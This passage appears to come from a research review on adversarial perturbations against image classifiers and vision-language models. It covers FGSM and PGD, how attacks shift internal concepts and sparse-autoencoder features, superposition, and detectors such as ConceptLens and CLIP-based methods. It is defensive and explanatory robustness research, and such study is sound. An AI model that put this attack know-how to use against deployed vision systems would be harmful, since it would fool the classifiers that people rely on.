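A network can learn more from larger sign-based perturbations. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD and a limit of 0.1 per value, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. New networks reached 77.2% accuracy with random targets and 51.5% with shifted ones. The random targets excluded the true class, so every training label was wrong. With another attack,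 which changed at most 150 pixels per image by any amount, networks still reached 54.9% with random targets, but only 16.8% with shifted ones.

Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure random noise instead of photographs, labelled each image with its target class, and trained new networks on the result. For handwritten digits, the networks classified about 28% to 33% of real test images correctly. For CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 10% with all three attacks, no better than guessing. They suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for the network to learn anything it can apply to them. The attacked classifier may also respond differently to noise, in which case the perturbations would contain less information about the classes. Either way, training on CIFAR-10 perturbations worked only when they were added to photographs.

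### Why learning from perturbations can work

A linear model with two classes shows how a faint perturbation can outweigh a whole photograph during training. Let s be the pattern of signs that most raises the score for class +1. An image xₙ with the new label tₙ, either +1 or −1, becomes xₙ + ε tₙ s. Suppose a simple learner multiplies each image by its label and adds up all N of them to get its weights:

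Σ tₙ(xₙ + ε tₙ s) = Σ tₙxₙ + εNs

The last term follows because tₙ² is always 1. If the labels are random and the images are centred on zero, the photographs largely cancel, and their sum grows only like √N. The perturbations all add up in the same direction, so their sum grows like N. With 50,000 training images, the perturbations are about 224 times larger relative to the photographs than they are in a single image. The learner's weights end up close to s, the signs of the first classifier's weights.

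A deep network has a different gradient for every image, so this cancellation argument does not automatically apply to it. In their first paper, Kumano and colleagues prove a version for networks with one hidden layer, on the assumption that the training images are almost orthogonal, meaning that they have almost no overlap with one another. An appendix covers sign perturbations, of the form

ε · t · sign(Σ λₖyₖxₖ)

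where the xₖ are the training images, the yₖ their true labels and the λₖ positive weights. The result resembles FGSM, but the attack targets a linear boundary that gives the same decisions as the network, and not the network's own loss. The permitted epsilon also has to shrink as images get larger, in proportion to 1/√d for d input values. FGSM experimenters usually keep epsilon fixed.

Their second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the assumption of orthogonal images and allows any epsilon. It requires a two-layer network with a very large number of hidden units. In the simplest case, the theorem gives the direction of the perturbation on an image xₙ as

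(T/N) Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder

Here T is the training time, and Φ is a positive weight that tends to be larger for training images similar to xₙ. The sum adds the images of one class and subtracts those of the other, so each perturbation is roughly a weighted difference between the two sets of images, for example birds and airplanes. The first term can grow with training time and image size, while the remainder stays small. A second theorem gives conditions under which a network trained only on such perturbations makes the same predictions as one trained on the clean images.

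Like FGSM, this theorem uses a single gradient step on the network's real loss. However, Kumano and colleagues divide the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign, so pixels with larger gradients still change more. The other paper uses the sign but does not attack the network itself, and neither paper covers ordinary FGSM at 8/255 on a deep network.

The theory is also limited to low-level features, as the paper notes. In its model, the class information is a mixture of raw training photographs, with no intermediate representation of wings or sky. A perturbation can therefore carry enough information to train a classifier without altering anything a person would call a concept.

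### Are the features useful for anything else?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a network trained with labels, but doubt that this makes them real features. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class. They argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

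They tested this on different images from those in the relabelling experiment, using another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. They started with an unrelated photograph and altered it until an ordinary network's last internal layer responded as it would to, say, a bird. They then labelled the image "bird", although it still looked like the original photograph. For comparison, they made a second set with an adversarially trained network, and those images came to resemble the labelled class.

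Li and colleagues then trained networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and three without. The three without labels trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. The researchers used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned about the classes, relative to the same method on natural images.

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust images gave 43% of normal accuracy with the copy-matching method and 31% with the worst of the four methods. The images from the adversarially trained network gave at least 79% with every method. The contrast was stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. There, the non-robust images gave 65% of normal accuracy with labels and 7% with copy-matching.

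These numbers show that non-robust features are less generally useful than visible ones, but they don't rule out class information in the non-robust ones. Training with labels pushes a network to use a faint pattern when only that pattern predicts the labels. Without labels, little in training favors the pattern over the unrelated photograph that fills the same image, so label-free methods would be expected to score low even if the class information is present.

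Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence from transfer tests, in which they attacked networks trained in each of the four ways and tried the attacked images on the others. The attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. The patterns in a perturbation therefore depend on the task the network learned as well as on the photographs.

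Other explanations of the relabelling result are also compatible with the perturbation carrying class information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute the result to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Menn and colleagues argue that faint shapes recognisable to people account for part of the effect of non-robust features.

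### Which wrong class does untargeted FGSM produce?

In the relabelling experiments, the experimenter chose the wrong class. In untargeted FGSM, the attacker names no target, but the cross-entropy loss still brings in every class through the softmax. Write zⱼ for the logit of class j, pⱼ for its probability and y for the true class. The gradient of the loss is then

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ, summed over the wrong classes

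The first part lowers the score of the true class, and the second raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network assigns it.

Suppose a network gives a cat image a probability of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for the other eight classes together. The loss gradient then puts a weight of 0.10 on lowering the "cat" score and a total weight of 0.10 on raising the scores of the wrong classes, with 80% of that total going to "dog". If the probabilities were instead 0.999 for "cat" and 0.0008 for "dog", the gradient would be much smaller, but "dog" would still get 80% of the weight on wrong classes. The sign function in FGSM discards the gradient's overall size.

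Untargeted FGSM should therefore tend to change the network's prediction to the class it had ranked second. On CIFAR-10, that would usually be a similar-looking class, such as dog for a cat or truck for an automobile. An airplane might be classified as a bird or a ship. The network would probably make the same kinds of mistakes on clean images.

The match need not be exact. The formula describes the gradient at the original image, but a step of 8/255 or 16/255 can move the image past the nearest boundary and into another class. The sign function also changes the direction of the gradient, and a class whose score is unusually sensitive to pixel changes can become the top prediction even if its initial probability was low. Some networks may also favour one class for any grainy image, whatever it shows.

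Menn and colleagues provide some support for the first part of the formula. They found that averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks mostly resemble an inverted copy of the object in the image, which weakens the original class, whereas targeted attacks more often add features of another class. In one example, a network changed its answer from "tree frog" to "African chameleon", a plausible second choice. Their main experiments used ImageNet and attacks other than FGSM, so they don't provide rates for CIFAR-10. The airplane images that Chang and colleagues studied can't be used to estimate a rate either, because the researchers selected images whose predicted class had already changed to "bird".

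Directly comparing the network's mistakes on clean and FGSM images requires a confusion table for each, which counts how often each true class receives each wrong label. A network with 95.3% accuracy makes only about 47 mistakes on the 1,000 clean test images in each class, so the share of airplanes it mistakes for birds is a rough estimate. The network's second choice on each correctly classified image provides a much larger sample, and can also be used to check whether FGSM moved that image to its second-choice class.

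If the tables match, similarity between the classes is enough to explain why the network classifies perturbed airplanes as birds, without supposing that FGSM edited a concept. The perturbation could still contain bird patterns, since raising the "bird" score may involve adding whatever texture the network associates with birds. A mismatch, such as perturbed cats regularly being classified as ships, would be evidence against the similarity explanation, but it could come from a weakness peculiar to that network, like the ones Nakkiran's attack exploits.

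## What happens to concepts inside the attacked network?

To find out whether an attack changes how a network represents wings or sky, researchers record a layer's activations for the clean and attacked images, then translate both into concepts. The translation is difficult because a layer produces hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which stand for anything a person could name.

### Reading concepts from activations

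One method uses example images to find a concept's direction in a layer's activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. They recorded one layer's activations for both sets and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary in activation space.

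An attack can change a layer's activations a lot while only slightly changing how strongly they represent a particular concept. Suppose a layer has three activations and the direction for "stripes" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image with activations (2, 1, 5) has a stripe reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If an attack changes the activations to (1.5, 1, 9), the reading falls only to 1.7, because most of the change is in the third activation, which has zero weight in the stripes direction.

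Kim and colleagues also measured how much a class score depends on a concept by calculating how fast the "zebra" score rises when the activations move slightly in the stripe direction. In an appendix, they used a one-step targeted FGSM attack to make a network label random noise and photographs of other subjects "zebra". The score's sensitivity to stripes differed between these images and real zebras, which suggests that the network can label an image "zebra" without processing it as it processes a real zebra. However, this sensitivity does not measure how many stripes the network detects.

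Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and kept only concepts with consistent results. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the direction can depend strongly on which non-concept pictures the researcher chooses. A small shift in a "wings" reading may therefore reflect the choice of those pictures as much as the attack.

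Matrix factorisation needs no example pictures of a concept. It looks for a small set of directions, called components, whose weighted sums approximate the activations at every position in many images. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions along which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative values, so its components add up like parts of an object. A person then looks at the image regions where a component is strong and names it, if it has an obvious name.

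A sparse autoencoder uses a much larger dictionary but only a few entries at a time. It rewrites a layer's activations h as

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

where each fᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, aᵢ is its strength in this image, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the strengths at zero. People still have to work out what each feature responds to. The autoencoder usually learns its dictionary from ordinary images, so it may describe an unfamiliar change as a mixture of familiar features that have little to do with it.

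### How far an attack moves the activations

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) applied factorisation to five ImageNet networks: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50. They used three gradient attacks, PGD, C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. On each network, they used each method to attack 50 images from each of eight classes towards each of the other seven, which gave 42,000 attacked images in total. All three attacks were targeted and took many steps, so none of the results are for FGSM itself.

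The cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, fell with depth in every network. It dropped to nearly 0.2 in the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet under BIM and PGD. C&W, which makes smaller perturbations, typically had less effect.

A similarity of 0.2 means that the network's activations for a garbage truck image perturbed to be classified as "banana" no longer resemble those for the clean image. They may not resemble the activations for a banana either, because activations can move away from their starting point in many directions.

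For fire trucks that ResNet18 misclassified as taxis, the component for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance, and the windshield component highlighted different parts of the image. BIM also produced a component that Mikriukov and colleagues could not interpret. They conclude that attacks alter existing concepts and that strong attacks replace some of them. The uninterpretable component suggests that the replacement need not be a concept people can name.

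They then subtracted the clean activations from the attacked ones and concluded that the resulting change consists of a few meaningful directions. The ResNet18 figures fit this conclusion less neatly. Under BIM, about 59 of 512 PCA components accounted for half the variation in the change, while 90% required about 299. Some directions clearly matter more than others, but the rest of the change is spread across many directions.

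The strongest directions depended on the target class. In ResNet50, attacks aimed at "taxi" shared similar components whether the image showed a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. This is weak evidence for a taxi concept because the result comes from the last block of the network, just below the class scores. Any successful attack has to favour the taxi weights there, so some similarity between the attacks is unavoidable.

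If untargeted FGSM mostly raises the score of the second-ranked class, as its gradient suggests, the direction in which it shifts late-layer activations should vary from image to image, even among images of airplanes.

To find where in the image the effect arises, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, removed the perturbation from one small region at a time and measured how the scores of the true and target classes changed. They also compared the perturbations from four attacks with maps of the regions that mattered most to the classifier. Iterative FGSM matched these maps worst because it also changes the background. They nonetheless report that a unit's sensitivity to attack is closely connected with how well it corresponds to a concept. A perturbation that ignores an object's outline can still disturb units that respond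 to the object's parts.

### Active features under FGSM

Gorton and Lewis tested FGSM. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of ResNet18 and counted the active features in clean and attacked ImageNet images, using 100,000 images for each condition.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
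| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

FGSM raises the count by 28% at the first convolution and by less than 2% at the last stage. PGD raises it slightly at the first convolution and to almost three times the clean count at the last stage.

The early rise under FGSM could simply be a reaction to grain, since the first layer of an image network responds mostly to edges and fine texture. The small rise at the end is harder to interpret because Gorton and Lewis report neither the epsilon nor the share of images that each attack fooled. If FGSM often failed, the average would include many images that the network still processed almost normally.

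A count also cannot show which concepts changed. Suppose a clean airplane image activates the features "wing", "engine", "sky" and "metal". An attack that replaces "wing" and "engine" with "beak" and "feather" leaves the count at four, although the network now represents a different object. Another attack might add three features for speckled texture, which would raise the count to seven without removing the original four. The figures 126.0 and 128.1 could therefore reflect almost no change in the active concepts or a nearly complete replacement of them.

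In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested named concepts directly by training detectors to score concepts such as "beard" or "bird" from 0 to 1 using a given layer's activations. A vision-language model supplied the labels, and a segmentation model marked where each concept appeared. They then applied FGSM to a ResNet-18 and to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

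The entropy of the concept scores is low when the scores are clear-cut and high when many are near the middle. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, FGSM raised the average entropy in one layer of the transformer from 0.223 to 0.379. Clean portraits that the transformer misclassified averaged only 0.246 in that layer, so the attack disturbed the concept scores more than an ordinary mistake did. On ImageNet, entropy in the transformer's first layer fell from 0.225 to 0.171, so the scores there became more clear-cut on attacked images.

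FGSM therefore changes the readings for concepts that people can name, including in layers that are not near the output. But entropy does not show which concepts' readings changed, and neither study included matched random noise. Ding and colleagues trained their detectors on ordinary activations, so the scores might become uncertain for any grainy image, even one the network still classifies correctly.

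### Superposition and interference

Gorton and Lewis expected more features to be active under attack because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In a layer with 100 dimensions, at most 100 directions can all be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents 500 features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others, an unwanted effect called interference.

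Suppose 100 features, which need not have anything to do with birds, each overlap with the "bird" direction by 0.05. An ordinary photograph activates three of them at a strength of 1, which adds 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 to the bird reading. The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.2, so this does no harm. An attacker who raises all 100 features by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is enough for the network to register a bird.

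This is the same build-up of small contributions that makes FGSM work on a linear score, except that the contributions come from features instead of pixels. It also suggests an answer between semantic concepts and pixel statistics. The perturbation may act on meaningful features, but which ones it acts on may depend on the angles between their directions rather than on their meanings.

The best causal evidence comes from toy models. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip when features formed pairs of opposite directions. They could not repeat this test on a real image classifier, ResNet18, because they had no way to control its superposition.

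In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) narrowed the layer just before the class scores. In their toy task, a network with as many hidden dimensions as classes learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 in which this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, and attacked them with PGD.

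Each class has its own direction in this layer, made up of the weights that compute its score. Here is an invented example with two dimensions, in which an attack shifts the activations from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6) to turn an airplane into a bird:

| Class | Direction | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bird | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
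| Ship | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.24 | +0.84 |
| Frog | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.80 | −0.68 | +0.12 |

The attack targeted only the bird and airplane scores, but the ship score rose more than the bird score. The frog score barely moved. The overlap between the directions is enough to raise the ship score, even if the perturbation contains nothing ship-like.

Stevinson and colleagues found such side effects in a real attack. When PGD made a transformer classify a truck as a car, it also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. To predict the pattern for an attack from class s to class t, they calculated

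w_c · (w_t − w_s)

for every other class c, where w_c is that class's direction. They compared the result with the effect of the perturbation on each score, estimated from the gradient at the pixels. The source and target classes were left out because the attack pushes them in a known direction anyway.

| Dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation at 2/255 | Correlation at 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 |
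|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 13.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 is less surprising given that every class score is a weighted sum of the same two activations, which tightly restricts how the ten scores can change together. If the attack shifts the activations roughly from the source direction towards the target direction, the prediction will be good. With ten activations instead of two, the activations can move in many other ways and still produce the wrong label.

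The last column matters more for explaining what causes adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack is about equally poor at every width, even though the average overlap falls from 0.61 to 0.12. Overlap between class directions predicts which other scores an attack will move, but in these networks it does not determine whether the attack works. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the nearly constant accuracy that low capacity is not the reason the networks are vulnerable. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Interference in earlier layers, which they did not measure here, could still contribute.

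An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has hundreds of activations before its ten class scores, so the class directions don't have to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without a narrow layer and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Between the weakest and strongest penalties, the number of dimensions the activations effectively used fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The side effects on a standard network therefore depend partly on a training setting with no obvious connection to concepts.

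Networks trained from different random starts developed similar patterns of overlap, and "cat" tended to be closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. A perturbation's side effects can therefore depend on how visually similar two classes are, even if the perturbation contains no picture of the second class.

### Do the changed features match the target class?

If an attack edited concepts, the features that changed most should relate to the new label. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. They used PGD to make the model favour the name of another class and compared its sparse autoencoder features before and after the attack. Hundreds of features usually changed, and those that changed most appeared random and had no direct connection with the target class.

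The same model responds differently to a deliberate edit of a concept. Rajaram and colleagues averaged the activations for images of one class, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the activations of a new image. When they shifted the activations for a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described an outdoor picnic. About 20 features reproduced most of the effect of such an edit, and those features responded to images of the two classes involved. Unlike the attack, a change of label made through concepts can be compact and easy to interpret.

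This finding is the clearest evidence here against a semantic account, but it is limited. An appendix describes it in a few paragraphs, with no table of features and no comparison with random noise. The attacks were optimised for a single prompt and often failed on others, which made them hard to study. The dictionary may also have split an unfamiliar change into hundreds of pieces that only look unrelated.

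This kind of result would be expected under superposition, since an attacker can gain from many features that overlap slightly with the target. The large rise in active features that Gorton and Lewis found under PGD also fits. Mikriukov and colleagues' target-specific directions do not necessarily conflict with it, because they looked for components shared by many attacked images. A shared push towards "taxi" can coexist with hundreds of changes that differ from one image to the next.

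*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) suggests that the way attacks affect features may vary with depth. It compared three attacks, none of them FGSM, on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. In the first block of the vision encoder, the three attacks activated many of the same features. Deeper in the model, one attack shared progressively fewer features with the other two. Reliable detection needed at least 128 features. The paper attributes the early overlap to fine texture and edges, which seems plausible and would also explain the early rise under FGSM in ResNet18.

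### Cause or trace

Later layers receive only the activations that earlier layers pass on, so the whole change in a late layer's activations causes the new label, almost by definition. It is less clear whether the part of that change that corresponds to a nameable concept helps cause the new label.

At the final layer, an experimenter can calculate how much a change in one concept contributes to the change in class scores. Suppose an attack raises the bird score relative to the airplane score by 5.0. The experimenter can split the change in activations into a part along the "wings" direction and a remainder, then multiply each by the difference between the bird and airplane weights. If the wing part contributes 0.4 and the remainder 4.6, the attack has changed the activation along the "wings" direction, but that change is mostly a side effect of the attack. At earlier layers, the experimenter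 has to add or remove the wing part and run the rest of the network to measure its effect.

Mikriukov and colleagues similarly took the clean activations for an image of a pickup truck, gradually added one component of the change caused by the attack, and ran the rest of the network. One or two of the three components were enough to lower confidence in "pickup" and raise it in "banana", though more slowly than the full change. The third usually strengthened the original class.

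This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect. But the components came from successful banana attacks, at layers close to the output, so they were likely to raise the banana score whatever else they represented. Calling them concepts adds little unless a person can say what they stand for. Comparing them with random directions of the same length would also help show how easily the prediction changes at that layer.

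In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues test whether the cause of the error lies in sparse autoencoder features. They used the image encoder of a CLIP model and 10,000 images that the model misclassified after an attack with an epsilon of 0.02 (about 5/255). They replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time. If the cause lay outside the features, this should have restored the correct label.

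| Accuracy with the reconstruction inserted | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Images with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The attack almost always still worked after the reconstruction, so the features retained whatever caused the error. Random noise changed few labels, with or without the reconstruction. But the dictionary had 49,152 features for 768 activations and could probably represent many kinds of change, including some with no meaning to a person. Stevinson and colleagues present these results as exploratory and do not identify the features responsible.

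Editing named concepts inside a network can change its prediction. Ding and colleagues took portraits of men that a network had classified as female, set the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, and rebuilt the activations from the edited scores. This corrected many of the predictions. However, the network had made these errors on ordinary, unattacked images, and reversing an FGSM attack in this way would be a more informative test.

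Their FGSM results provide some evidence that changes in named concepts are not what drives the errors. Ding and colleagues measured the distance between clean and attacked concept scores, where zero means no difference:

| Network and images | Accuracy under FGSM | Distance at the first layer tested | Distance at the last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CelebA | 70.1% | 0.178 | 0.119 |
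| ResNet-18, CelebA | 39.8% | 0.066 | 0.109 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 11.8% | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9.5% | 0.030 | 0.047 |

The transformer on CelebA had the largest shifts in these concepts but made the fewest mistakes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the shifts caused most of the errors. The comparison between datasets is loose, because CelebA has two possible answers and ImageNet has 1,000, and each used its own list of concepts. But the two CelebA networks faced the same task, and the one whose concept scores moved more was still more accurate under attack. For FGSM, a late shift towards the new class is part of what causes the errors, while the measured shifts in concepts such as "beard" look more like a side effect of the attack.

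## Does a second model see the object concepts shift?

Chang and colleagues measure concepts with ConceptLens, a tool that takes its concept scores from the vision-language model ALBEF rather than from the attacked network, so they don't have to name the attacked network's internal features. Their results are the most direct support for the claim that FGSM shifts object concepts on CIFAR-10.

### How ConceptLens scores an image

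ALBEF has three parts, as Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) explain in *Align before Fuse*. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, and a fusion encoder combines the two. ConceptLens takes three measures from them:

1. Image-text similarity. ALBEF reduces the image and a sentence to 256 numbers each, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In training, it learned to give a photograph a higher total with its own caption than with other captions.
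2. The probability of a masked concept word. ALBEF also learned to fill in words missing from a caption, using the image and the remaining words. ConceptLens can hide "airplane" in "this is an image of an airplane" and record the probability ALBEF gives to that word.
3. Attention maps. For each word, the fusion encoder gives more weight to some regions of the image than to others. ConceptLens maps these weights, for example to find which region goes with "wings".

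A detector then combines the measures. Chang and colleagues fit it to clean images only, and it flags any image whose measures are too far from the clean average:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of measures for one image, μ is their average over clean images, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. With a single measure, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose clean airplanes have an average similarity of 0.30 to the "airplane" sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attacked airplane that scores 0.22 is four standard deviations away, so the detector would probably flag it. If the same image scores 0.12 with the "bird" sentence, ALBEF still matches it better with "airplane", so an image can have a large D without ALBEF matching it to a different object.

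### The results on CIFAR-10

Chang and colleagues attacked a standard convolutional network and kept 500 successful attacks of each kind, made from 500 randomly chosen test images. The table gives the share that the detector flagged, first with ALBEF and then with BLIP, a related vision-language model which they tested in an appendix. At these settings, the detector flagged at most 1.5% of clean images.

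| Attack | Flagged with ALBEF | Flagged with BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 100% | 99.5% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 93% | 99.5% |
| Three-pixel attack | 90% | 100% |
| C&W | 66% | 99.5% |
| DeepFool | 52.5% | 99.5% |

They also compared the image-text similarities of clean and attacked images. The two groups formed clearly separate peaks with FGSM and PGD at 16/255, but overlapped with an attack that changed only three pixels.

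For the airplanes classified as "birds" at 16/255, the concept scores, which were masked-word probabilities, shifted slightly for "airplane" and more for "body" and "sky". Chang and colleagues also describe the attention maps for two of these images. In one, the region for "wings" resembled a bird spreading its wings, and attention on "sky" increased. In the other, attention on "body" scattered across the picture, and they suggest that the model may have mistaken the scene for one large bird and two small ones.

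Chang and colleagues conclude that large perturbations can alter an image's semantics, while small ones can fool a classifier without changing the semantics much.

### What the detection rates measure

The detector's sentence uses the attacked network's predicted label, not the true one. A clean airplane image is paired with "this is an image of an airplane", but an attacked airplane image that the network classifies as a bird is paired with "this is an image of a bird". The image and the sentence therefore disagree even if the attack did not change the visible content. An unaltered airplane photograph paired with the "bird" sentence would probably look unusual to the detector too, but Chang and colleagues do not report that test.

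This mismatch cannot fully explain the results with ALBEF. Every successful C&W attack also produces a wrong label, yet the detector flagged only 66% of those images, so something else must raise the rate for FGSM. It could be the larger perturbation, or FGSM's wrong labels could be less similar to the true ones. An attack that barely crosses a class boundary may tend to change the label from cat to dog, while a large FGSM step may change it to something less similar.

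The BLIP results complicate the argument about large and small perturbations. If C&W and DeepFool leave the semantics almost unchanged, and the detector measures semantic change, it should miss many of these images with either model. With BLIP, it caught 99.5% of both. BLIP may be better at detecting that an airplane does not match the word "bird", and that mismatch could explain all of its detection rates. It may also respond to faint traces that ALBEF misses. In either case, the gap between FGSM and C&W that supports the conclusion about semantics is partly due to ALBEF.

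Another appendix, which covers only the airplane class, gives some evidence that FGSM images look unusual even with the right label. Using the sentence "This is an image of an airplane", the detector flagged 99.5% of FGSM images at 8/255. If these were attacked images of airplanes, as the description suggests, the sentence matched what they showed. The rates for C&W and DeepFool were 86% and 76%, also well above the false alarm rate.

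The similarity comparison is better evidence than the detection rates because Chang and colleagues restored the correct labels before making it. The separate peaks for FGSM at 16/255 must therefore come from a change in the image. But they compared attacked images only with clean ones, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a comparison with images containing matched random noise. That comparison matters because graininess alone could change an image's similarity to "airplane" without making the image any more like a bird.

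ALBEF may be especially sensitive to grain on such small pictures. It was trained on crops of 256 by 256 pixels, and enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to that size turns each original pixel into an 8 by 8 block. The encoder divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each patch covers only four original pixels. Enlarging also turns pixel-sized speckle into soft coloured blotches, which few captioned photographs on the web contain.

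A simple reaction to pixel damage might not be enough to explain the result. Chang and colleagues also tested MagNet, a detector that measures how badly a trained network reconstructs an image, and it caught only 7% of the FGSM images at 8/255 and 45% at 16/255. However, Shah and colleagues' Fourier-based detector did far better on CIFAR-10 without using any concepts, so MagNet may just be a weak detector.

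ConceptLens also finds concept shifts in unaltered photographs. In a separate experiment on privacy, Chang and colleagues selected the high-risk CIFAR-10 images, those whose presence in a network's training set was easiest to infer. Among the airplanes, high-risk and low-risk images had markedly different scores for "airplane", and their scores for "wings" differed even more. A detector fitted to the low-risk images flagged every high-risk one, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The high-risk images are atypical of their class, so a concept shift in ALBEF can mean that an image is an unusual example of an airplane, without any change in what it depicts.

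### "Body", "sky" and the attacked network

The analysis of individual concepts covers one class pair at one epsilon. Chang and colleagues do not give the number of images, but a random 500 from CIFAR-10 would contain about 50 airplanes, and only some of those would be misclassified as birds. They describe the shifts as subtle or more significant but give no figures, and they do not report whether the score for "bird" rose. A rise would matter more than the change in "sky", because "sky" fits both animals and aircraft.

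The shifts for different words are also hard to compare, because ALBEF predicts a masked word partly from the rest of the sentence. The study's longest sentence about airplanes described an airplane "with its wings and body in the sky". If ConceptLens hides only "airplane", the words "wings" and "sky" make it easy to guess, so the image adds little. If it hides "body", "tail" or "engines" would fit the sentence equally well, so the prediction may depend more on the image. The wording could therefore explain the smaller shift for "airplane".

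This would not explain everything, because "sky" is also easy to guess after "airplane" and "wings" but shifted more than "airplane" did. A simple test would be to change the sentence and check whether the same words still shift the most.

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues report that adding "sky", or "wings", "body" and "sky", to the sentence did not consistently improve detection over "airplane" alone. They suggest that these details may vary more from one airplane to another than between a clean image and its attacked version. They still regard the finer concepts as useful for explaining an attack, even if not for detecting it. But if ordinary variation is that large, a difference in "body" or "sky" between two small groups of images is harder to attribute to the attack. Comparing each attacked image with its own clean version would remove most of that variation.

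A more basic problem with Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the attacked network relies heavily on "body" and "sky" is that ALBEF's scores depend only on the image and the sentence. Suppose an FGSM image fools one CIFAR-10 network but not another. ALBEF would give that image the same scores for "body" and "sky" either way, so we cannot tell from the scores which network relies on those concepts. The attention maps have the same problem because they show where ALBEF's weights fell, not what the attacked network responded to. Finding out what the network relied on requires changing its inputs or activations and observing its answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the root cause of a failure, and leave causal analysis to future work.

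### Noise as the signal in CLIP

CLIP, which like ALBEF learned from captioned images, can detect FGSM without any class names, as shown in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare each image with ten sentences about damage, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". They use 200 clean images to estimate how the ten similarities normally vary together, and combine the similarities into one score.

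They attacked four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, with epsilon at 8/255 for FGSM. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The wavelet method simply estimates pixel noise, without a vision-language model.

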